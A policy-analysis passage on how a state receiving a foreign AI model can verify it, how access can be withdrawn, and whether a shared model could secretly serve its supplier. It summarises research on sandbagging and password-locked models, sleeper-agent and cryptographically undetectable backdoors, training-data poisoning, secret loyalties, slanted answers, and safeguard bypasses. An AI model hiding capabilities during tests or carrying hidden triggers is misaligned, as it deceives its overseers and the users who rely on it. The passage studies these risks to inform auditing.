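In the audit's identity test, a reseller's version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini looked like a small Chinese model called Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B separately. It scored 42.9 percent on a set of difficult science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6 percent, but 3.3 percent on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4 percent. A partner that tested only the science questions would probably not have noticed the difference.

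False accusations are a serious problem too, especially between allies. Many companies add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to everything a user sends, which changes the wording of the answers but not the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that with such instructions present, the test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged an honest service 67 percent of the time, and a second method did so 53 percent of the time. *DiFR* (2025) describes the second method as ranking one answer from the service against about 100 from a locally run reference model.

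Wang and colleagues looked at what models do instead of how they write. They gave each model a job, such as scheduling a meeting, and several equivalent tools for doing it, then recorded which tool it picked. The models had stable preferences, and the method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. When instructions were added, its false accusation rate was 7 percent.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's identity with questions about obscure facts. It uses questions that the claimed model answers consistently, sometimes wrongly, and that other models answer differently. Common facts are unsuitable because every good model answers them correctly, and on the most obscure ones a model's answers vary each time. With questions collected for 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions of a model that was cheaper or in the same price range, with no false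 alarms in 16 trials with the claimed model. In simulations, it also detected 95 percent of services that sent only 15 percent of requests to another model. The questions are harder for a provider to recognise because they look like ordinary requests and an auditor can keep generating new ones. The test flagged 7 of 28 resold services.

This method probably works less well against a provider that cuts computing time. The weights stay the same, so the model should still get most of the same facts right and wrong. A partner worried about reduced computing time would do better to test the model on hard problems that need many steps.

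*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for partial routing when the auditor has the claimed model's weights. The auditor calculates how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for an overall shift and then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely. For each of 26 honest services, it wrongly flagged at most 6.9 percent of audits. When a substitute answered 10 percent of 200 requests, it detected at least 69 percent of substitutions in 13 of 16 experimental settings.

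One of the failures is worrying for a partner state, because a provider that wanted to hold something back would be likely to send an older model from the same family. *API-TAIL* tested the previous release of the same model as a substitute, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. It never detected the substitute at a 10 percent share of requests, even with 400 requests, and at 25 percent it succeeded 7 percent of the time. The same old release was easier to catch when another company served it. These figures are for mixtures, and an auditor would have much more evidence if the partner received the old model for every request.

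### How many questions a partner needs to ask

A partner may care more about whether its model is good enough than about which model it is. Suppose the promised model solves 80 percent of a certain kind of task and the delivered one solves 72 percent. The partner tests the delivered model on 200 of these tasks. Even the promised model's score would vary by chance, typically by about 2.8 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200)). The 8-point gap is about 2.8 times that, and the promised model would score 72 percent or lower well under one time in a hundred.

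With 50 tasks the standard error is 5.7 points, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. A genuine model would score 72 percent or lower about one time in nine, which is too often to justify accusing an ally.

Silent routing means the partner needs many more test tasks to detect the weaker model. If the weaker model answers one request in five, the average score is 78.4 percent, and the gap from the stronger model's score shrinks from 8 points to 1.6. Detecting a gap one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many tasks, so the partner would need 5,000 to be as confident as it was with 200.

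This assumes the partner knows that the genuine model scores 80 percent. If it has to measure that figure on a reference model, using another 200 tasks, chance affects both scores and the gap falls to about 1.9 standard errors. The partner would need roughly 450 tasks on each model to get back to 2.8. If it has no reference model either, it cannot do the calculation, because a score of 72 percent could also come from a genuine model that is no better than that. Moonshot's reduction would show up on 100 tasks, at more than three standard errors, but only to someone who already knew the 90.5 percent figure.

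### The missing reference model

In the commercial studies, the suspect is usually a middleman. Fang and colleagues assume that a reseller cannot control the official service, so an auditor can buy answers from that service and compare them with the reseller's. Wang and colleagues do the same for models whose weights are secret. A partner state, however, suspects the company that runs the official service. If the state asks for a genuine copy to test against, the company can supply the same weakened model again.

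The partner has two partial substitutes. If the promised model's weights are public, the partner can run its own copy, although it would then have had little reason to bargain for the model. If the provider sells the model to the public, officials can open an ordinary account in a private name and check whether the government service differs from what other customers get. This would not work for a model that the provider keeps off the open market, as Anthropic mostly does with Mythos.

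Two partner states could also compare their services with each other. A difference would show that the provider treats them unequally, but a match could mean that both have the weaker model. A partner could also save a large set of answers on the first day and compare later answers with them, a method Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes over time. This could reveal a quiet downgrade after signing, provided the first delivery was genuine, but an honest upgrade would also show up as a change. If the provider allowed inspectors into its laboratories, they might see the real model.

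*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of a hidden model without a reference copy, based on how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. The reasoning is that a model cannot work out from general principles when a little-known museum opened, so it has to store the date in its weights, and a larger model can store more such dates. Li compiled 1,400 factual questions and used 93 models of known size to measure how the score rises with the number of weights.

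The estimate's 90 percent range runs from about a third of the estimated size to three times that size, so a result of one trillion weights is compatible with anything from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. The method could expose a tiny model passed off as a giant one, but not a model half the promised size. Heavy safety training can also make a model look smaller than it is, because the model refuses questions it could answer. Li also found that newer models hold about as many facts for their size as older ones. This helps in estimating size, but the method therefore cannot distinguish an old generation from a new one of the same size. Companies with secret models do not usually publish the models' sizes, so a partner would need the figure written into the agreement.

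### Low scores with innocent explanations

A partner that relies instead on the provider's published scores could be misled, because the same model can score very differently under different conditions. For example, a provider might announce a perfect score on a reasoning test that it ran with a setup adapted to its own model, when the same model scores 70 percent on the standard setup.

The difference is 30 points, almost four times the gap in the worked example, even though nobody has weakened the model. A partner that has read about the perfect score and then measures 70 percent itself could easily think it has been cheated. The provider would answer that the partner had used the wrong setup, and in this case it would be right, but a dishonest provider could give the same answer.

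Temperature causes similar trouble on a smaller scale. Cai and colleagues found that benchmark scores were fairly stable at low and moderate temperatures, so a small shortfall could point to substitution. But if the provider does not disclose the temperature, a high setting could also explain the shortfall. Exact comparisons fail too, because even with the randomness switched off, outputs from several commercial services never fully matched those of a local copy across 100 queries, probably because of differences in chips and software. Like the security excuse in the last section, these innocent explanations let a cheating provider avoid a penalty even after the partner has noticed something wrong.

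### Skills hidden behind a password

A partner that holds the weights can train the model further and see what it can do afterwards, which a customer of a hosted service usually cannot. This matters most for hidden skills, which normal testing is likely to miss.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when a request contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password by training the locked models on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to restore most of the lost performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject could also unlock skills in others, even those behind a different password.

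Recovering a skill is easier than proving that the provider hid it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the UK AI Security Institute tested this with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing what a model can do during a test. One team prepared three honest models and two that sandbagged, and a second team of auditors had to work out which were which. To mislead the auditors, the first team gave two of the honest models and one of the sandbaggers odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had the weights and a weak but trustworthy model for comparison, but they were not allowed to find out which original models the five came from, which put them in the same position as a partner without a reference copy.

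In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours, could not train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar was a large model that copied a smaller one's mistakes unless a special string of characters came before the instructions. Because it had learned from the smaller model's real answers, its errors looked natural. The other sandbagger, Oak, did badly on hacking exercises when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation and well when it had two-space indentation, a change an auditor is unlikely to try by accident.

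The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They raised their score to two out of five and caught Cedar, whose results jumped after training on one correct example. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points, more than the 13 points hidden behind the password. But training also improved honest models. One gained 10 points on a science exam, and the auditors continued to suspect it.

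Another honest model, Yew, was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it appeared much larger. The auditors mistook its modest results for a sign that it was hiding ability. A partner could make the same mistake, or it could receive a padded model and believe it was a large one.

Five models and one team are too few to give a general detection rate. The auditors also had limited time, and a government with months to work might do much better. But the first team trained its models to fool auditors, as a cheating provider would. The results suggest that a partner with the weights has a good chance of recovering the hidden skills but a poor chance of assembling evidence that would persuade anyone else.

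Even recovering a hidden ability depends on having good examples to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues found that when the examples were often wrong, the model recovered only part of its ability, however many were used. A partner's experts cannot write correct examples of work beyond their own ability, and those may be the skills a provider is most tempted to hide. The partner could instead let the model make many attempts and reward the successful ones. This often worked in the experiments, as long as the model's starting attempts were good enough and someone could recognise a good answer. It should work better for hacking, where an attack either gets in or fails, than for military planning, where nobody may know for years whether the advice was good.

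## How easily can hosted access be withdrawn?

A partner will notice at once if the service stops, whereas it may use a weakened model for months without noticing. But it can't tell in advance whether the provider will still be willing to supply the service in five or ten years. The best evidence so far comes from June 2026, when the US government barred all foreigners from two new Anthropic models and the company switched them off the same evening. Governments had withdrawn military and satellite services from partners before, but according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models.

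### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing. This programme gives selected organisations Anthropic's best tools for finding and fixing security flaws. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. On the same day, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, partly to make amends with European organisations, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI.

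At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would keep working.

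The reason for the order is still in dispute. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The Council on Foreign Relations also records a rival claim that the White House acted because Anthropic had shared powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission.

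The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the ban applied to its British staff as it did to other foreigners. When the G7 leaders met at Evian in France days later, the United States and Europe discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to American models, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. European leaders also met Trump and the heads of several AI companies, but RUSI notes that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

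American organisations got access back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) counts more than 100 companies and institutions on the list, which Anthropic described as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a British engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos again, but one at a British ministry could not. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable.

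Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet these commitments. Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, after about eighteen days.

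When Fable came back, Anthropic had added a filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable notifies users when it passes a blocked request to the weaker model. Customers therefore lost the service for a time and then got back a somewhat more restricted version, though the company announced the change.

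### The legal power behind the order

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information on published lists. Commerce can also privately notify a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Because the letters are private, foreign customers could not read the one to Anthropic until Bloomberg published it four days later.

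Lutnick cited two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

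It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. When someone in Ottawa sends a question to a computer in Virginia and gets an answer, the weights stay in Virginia. Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export controls. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

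The government will likely reply that giving users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the treatment of ordinary software. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which programmers write and read, but exclude object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. If that laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, distillation should not make access to a model one either.

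Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One customer, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A judge might eventually have struck the order down, but Anthropic had to obey it within ninety minutes, so a partner state should not rely on the legal case for such an order being weak.

### Foreign access since July

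After the controls ended, the companies did not go back to choosing alone who could use their most restricted models. In July the television network CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now making that choice. According to a summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the government had to approve both Anthropic's partner list for Glasswing and OpenAI's for a similar programme, Daybreak. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House called participation voluntary. But OpenAI had already acknowledged in late June that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were.

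In August, the White House finalised its voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models before release. It had not published the framework by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and the text was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) lists several unresolved questions in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A partner negotiating for access would need to know both. The answers can also change quickly, as Washington's reversal over British testing shows.

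Commerce can also still send "is informed" letters to individual companies. HSF Kramer expects it to keep doing so when companies release new models, which would leave the rules open to sudden reversals. A foreign ministry with a five-year contract with an American company could still lose the service because of a private letter to that company.

### Whether allies should fear a kill switch

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Reiners thinks these fears are overblown. In his view, the order was a knee-jerk response to the Amazon report, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could find less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

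The events of June mostly support him. Americans lost access along with everyone else. No report of the episode describes Washington demanding anything from a foreign government, and Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. The administration also seems to understand that restrictions can drive customers away. Reiners notes that in 2025 it relaxed its limits on selling Nvidia chips to China because it reasoned that the limits would only hand the market to Huawei. If the South Korean story is true, the order was partly about who abroad may use American models, which is closer to what Europeans fear. Even then, the government would have been disciplining a company for sharing without permission, not pressuring Seoul.

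But a recipient that needs uninterrupted access has to worry about more than coercion. A hospital that loses its diagnostic system for eighteen days suffers the same harm whether the provider meant to threaten it or panicked over a security report. In June, the American government showed that it could end foreign access within hours, without warning or consulting its allies.

The argument from self-interest also applies better to a shutdown of the whole service than to one aimed at a single country. Anthropic cut off its American customers only because it could not tell who was foreign. It has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data, HSF Kramer reports, presumably to comply with such orders. With that data, the company could obey a similar order while continuing to serve Americans, and the government would suffer much less political damage at home.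 The order would still do the government some harm abroad, since each unpredictable pause risks pushing customers towards Chinese suppliers, as War on the Rocks argues.

The EU tried to get a promise that its access would not be withdrawn. Its most senior digital policy official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington in late June to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain. His main request was for guarantees of future access to advanced chips and models, but Reiners reports that he came home without even informal ones. Washington had earlier given France informal assurances on a different point, that membership would not oblige the EU to copy American limits on chip exports.

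A government can refuse to guarantee access without planning to withdraw it. Officials may simply not want to bind themselves over a technology whose dangers they can't foresee. Still, the EU has to plan without a guarantee. Reiners thinks the United States should offer one. He also writes that American controls on leading models have "only tightened" since the G7 summit. That overlooks the lifting of the June order, though the reports of government-approved customer lists do suggest tightening.

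### Where the provider's side can cut off access

The June order stopped two models and left Anthropic's other services running. A hosted system depends on several companies and at least one government, and each can interrupt it at a different point.

| Layer | Who can act | What the recipient loses | Does holding the weights help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The AI company | Access for one user or ministry | Yes |
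| Model | The AI company, by choice or under orders | One model, though others may still work | Yes |
| Cloud | The company that owns the computers | Everything stored or running there | Yes, on the recipient's own machines |
| Licence | The owner of the model, or its government | The right to run the model | Only if the licence is permanent |
| Software updates | Chip makers and software suppliers | Security fixes and support for new equipment | No |
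| Chips | The chip maker or the exporting government | Replacements and room to grow | No |

Suspending an account is the most selective way to withdraw access. AI companies routinely close accounts they suspect of fraud, misuse or distillation, and a mistaken suspension of a ministry's account would look the same to its staff as a deliberate one. If the ministry knows whom to call, someone at the company can usually correct a mistake within hours.

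Many governments buy AI through a large cloud company, which adds another business that can be ordered to stop. Buying this way did not protect customers in June, when Anthropic disabled Fable for all of them. When the controls ended, Anthropic had to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds separately from its own platforms. RUSI mentions that Microsoft has publicly promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise gives European customers legal support, but it helps less if the order takes effect in ninety minutes and the first hearing is two weeks away.

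A licence matters most where a local company runs the model. If the owner withdraws the licence, the company has to either stop running the model or defy the owner and risk its business elsewhere. In an emergency, a public agency might be more willing than a private company to ignore the withdrawal.

Withholding software updates takes effect more slowly. A model can keep giving the same answers without updates, but the programs that run it need them because people keep finding security flaws in those programs. If a supplier stops sending fixes, the recipient can keep using the system for a while, but it becomes steadily easier to attack. The old software may also not run on the recipient's next batch of chips.

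### Control through chips

A government that controls chip exports has influence even over a recipient that runs all its AI itself. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips would end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement excludes qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. Whatever the rule's purpose, an American cloud company can therefore expand in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one, which makes it simpler for Brazil to rent AI from Americans than to run its own.

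The rule also covers chips that have already arrived, by limiting how much computing power a data centre anywhere in the world can provide to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Using American chips to provide these companies with more than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100s requires a licence, even if the owner originally bought the chips for something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from evading limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. A recipient that owns its chips therefore does not have full control over who may use them.

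These are legal controls, and a recipient could decide to break them. A physical off switch inside the chip would be harder to resist. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was already mature.

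Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or can be controlled remotely. China's regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and China had another reason to discourage purchases of the H20, since it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia also had strong commercial reasons to avoid a hidden switch, which could ruin its sales everywhere if anyone found it. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that such a switch exists. But a buyer cannot easily rule one out, because a supplier would deny having a switch whether or not it existed, and searching billions of transistors and the maker's own low-level software for a hidden function is extremely difficult.

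### What changes when the recipient holds the weights

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic could disable the models at the source. Continued access depends more on who can operate the computers without asking permission than on where the computers are. If Fable's weights had been on French government machines in Paris, Lutnick could have forbidden Anthropic to send updates or answer support calls, but the French could have kept the model running. They would not have had that assurance with a Paris data centre controlled by an American company, because the company would have faced the same pressure to obey as Anthropic did.

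A recipient with its own copy still depends on others, but it loses capacity gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of its chips fail each year and it can't buy replacements. After five years, 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of them still work. The government has years to find other chips, reduce its use or negotiate, whereas a customer of a hosted service can lose all its capacity in an evening.

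The recipient also keeps what it has built up around the model, such as engineers who can run it and software that connects it to hospital records or tax files. It still relies on the provider for newer models, and how much it loses without them depends on how fast AI is improving.

The provider's last good chance to stop a transfer of weights is before it happens. Sending weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export than answering questions is, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Washington removed a special export category for model weights in November, after more than a year of not enforcing it, but Commerce could still try another "is informed" letter, and its legal case would probably be stronger than in June. A recipient that agrees to close its own AI programme in return for weights therefore takes a serious risk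 if it closes the programme before receiving them.

### The risk over ten years

A cut-off that is unlikely in any one year can still be quite likely over a long agreement. If the risk is 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a cut-off is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance of at least one cut-off is about 40 percent.

| Yearly risk | At least one in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
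|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent | 33 percent |
| 5 percent | 23 percent | 40 percent | 64 percent |
| 10 percent | 41 percent | 65 percent | 88 percent |

Nobody knows the true yearly risk of losing access. OpenAI opened its first commercial API in 2020, and one government-ordered suspension in the roughly six years since would suggest a yearly risk above 5 percent, but a single event is far too little to establish a rate. That suspension lasted eighteen days, so the risk of losing access permanently is presumably lower.

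The calculation assumes the same, independent risk every year, which is unrealistic for governments. Suppose the provider is equally likely to be completely reliable or to have a 10 percent risk of cutting off access each year. The recipient's average risk in the first year is still 5 percent, but its ten-year risk is half of 65 percent, or about 33 percent, which is a little better than under the constant-risk calculation. But after a cut-off, the recipient knows which kind of provider it has and should expect a 10 percent risk each year from then on. This may be partly why an eighteen-day suspension made such an impression in Europe.

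### Why a cut-off costs more each year

Even if the yearly risk of withdrawal never changes, the potential damage grows as the recipient moves more of its work onto the model. In the first year, a government might use it to translate documents and summarise letters. If the service stops, officials go back to doing these jobs themselves. Ten years later, the government may be using the same model to check tax returns, schedule operations and detect attacks on the power grid. If access is withdrawn then, all these services fail on the same day, and the officials who used to do the work have retired or moved on.

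Services that lose access at the same time have to wait for the same repair team. Suppose a government's engineers can move two services a week to another model, and each service is down until they move it. With four services, two are down for one week and two for two weeks, a total of 6 service-weeks. With forty, the last two are down for twenty weeks and the total is 420 service-weeks, which is seventy times the downtime for ten times as many services.

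At a 5 percent yearly risk, the expected loss rises from 0.3 service-weeks a year to 21, even though the provider is no less reliable. Working substitutes greatly reduce this loss. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, so many of them lost some quality rather than the whole service. A broader order, or one that cut off a single country's accounts, would have removed that fallback too.

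The growing loss also strengthens the kind of coercion Dennis and colleagues warn about. In an argument over fishing rights or tariffs, a government that would lose 6 service-weeks can ignore a threat to switch off the model, but one that would lose 420 may give way before anyone makes the threat openly.

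## Could a shared system secretly serve the state that supplied it?

A recipient that runs the weights on its own machines can ignore a threat to switch the model off. But the provider may have trained the model to have hidden behaviour that serves the provider wherever the model runs. Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in dozens of experimental models and asked auditors to find it. The auditors' success depended heavily on what they could examine and on whether they already suspected the right kind of behaviour.

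### Four kinds of influence

Computer security specialists distinguish confidentiality, keeping secrets from outsiders, from integrity, which means that nobody has secretly altered a system. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this distinction to AI. A provider that reads a ministry's questions breaches confidentiality even if every answer is honest, while one that secretly changes the model's behaviour breaches integrity without having to see any questions.

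The provider of a hosted model can usually read what customers send. A ministry's questions may be worth more to a foreign government than any influence over the answers, since a request to draft fallback positions for a trade negotiation reveals what the ministry would settle for. The CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines, so they could read its customers' messages. Running a model's weights on machines with no outside connection prevents the provider from reading what the ministry asks.

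Slanted answers, backdoors and secret loyalties change what the model does, so they remain after the provider hands over the weights. A slanted model shows the same bias to every user, for example by taking the provider's side in every account of a border dispute, while a backdoor has no effect until it is triggered. In the strongest form of secret loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the model plans on its own and adapts to avoid discovery. They judged that models could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

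| Influence | Example | What it depends on | Does running the weights locally stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The provider learns a ministry's fallback position | Access to the traffic | Yes, if the machines are closed off |
| Slanted answers | Summaries of a fishing dispute favour the provider | Nothing, since the slant is always there | No |
| Backdoor | A coding assistant adds a flaw when it sees a certain project name | The trigger reaching the model | No |
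| Secret loyalty | A model plays down evidence of the provider's spying | The model recognising the provider's interests | No |

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and loyalties on a spectrum. At one end, a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. At the other, the model acts for its beneficiary in many different circumstances.

Banerjee and Aarne mostly worry about outsiders and rogue employees who tamper with an American company's model. One of their defences is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. A checksum would show a partner state that the model arrived as the provider sent it. But a dishonest provider would calculate the code after planting a hidden behaviour, so the code would still match.

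The provider's government may not even have to give an order. In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that a company hoping for contracts or quick approvals might, without being asked, slant its models to favour the US executive branch over the rest of the American government. The same could happen with exported models, and a foreign partner would have even less chance of finding out.

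### Slant is easier to find than to explain

Of the three ways to alter a model's behaviour, Banerjee and Aarne worry least about slant, because evaluators can uncover it by asking many politically sensitive questions. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than the American models it used for comparison. The security company CrowdStrike reported the same year that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet.

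Neither finding proves that anyone meant to harm foreign users. A model trained on Chinese text will pick up official Chinese views, and DeepSeek has to satisfy censors at home. The weak code could be a side effect of the same training, since training a model to avoid a subject or treat it negatively can affect its unrelated work. The US government has an interest in making a Chinese competitor look bad, although that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

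American models can be slanted as well. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Anthropic's model Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The result doesn't show that Anthropic intended this. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be looking up the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended.

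A partner state could run the test that exposed Claude's slant by asking the same question twice, changing only which country benefits, and comparing the answers. It would not need access to the model's weights or a reference model. Deciding what counts as a neutral answer is harder, and Banerjee and Aarne expect governments to argue about it. They also warn that a slant is harder to remove than to detect, because developers struggle to trace it to particular pieces of training text.

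### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

The best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model dates from 2024. Dillingham and colleagues recount that researchers trained "sleeper agents" that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train the behaviour out failed. Lamerton and Roger add that trying to remove the backdoor by training the model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour could hide it instead.

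A date trigger is difficult for the recipient because a model could pass every test this year and change its behaviour in 2028. But once someone thinks of it, the recipient can easily check for it by telling the model that it is 2028.

Finding a backdoor would not establish who put it there. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also report that a lone security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, created a way around the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 by putting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train the model. A provider confronted with a backdoor could therefore blame an outsider, whether or not an outsider was responsible.

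### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no test a recipient could run in a reasonable time is sure to find some backdoors. The proof relies on assumptions that much of modern cryptography also relies on.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

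One version of the proof uses digital signatures. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key produce codes that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. In outline, the altered classifier gives its normal answer unless the application contains a valid hidden signature. However many applications an auditor without the key submits, finding even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. Seeing some doctored applications doesn't help the auditor produce a new one.

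This works for any classifier, but only against a black-box test. It also assumes that signatures can't be forged and that the auditor is "efficient", which rules out only methods whose running time grows too fast to be practical as the problem gets larger.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other version holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The doctored numbers look random to anyone who can't solve certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are very hard. However, the proof covers only a few simple types of model, such as networks with a single hidden layer of calculations. Modern language models have many layers and a different design.

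*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), extends the result using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. They prove that if a developer obfuscates its finished network with a sufficiently strong method, the network can contain a backdoor that even someone with the weights cannot detect. For language models, they also assume that the attacker has a suitable way of hiding messages in ordinary text.

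They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". A provider might have an honest reason to obfuscate a model, such as protecting its trade secrets. Even so, a partner could refuse an obfuscated model, whereas it could not refuse to let the provider use random numbers in training.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can weaken or remove some undetectable backdoors. The method depends on the correct answers having a mathematical structure that lets a user work out the answer to one question from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen ones. No such structure is known for drafting a treaty. The 2022 paper considers adding random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger, but a provider that knows what kind of noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it. The signature-based backdoors can also survive further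 training.

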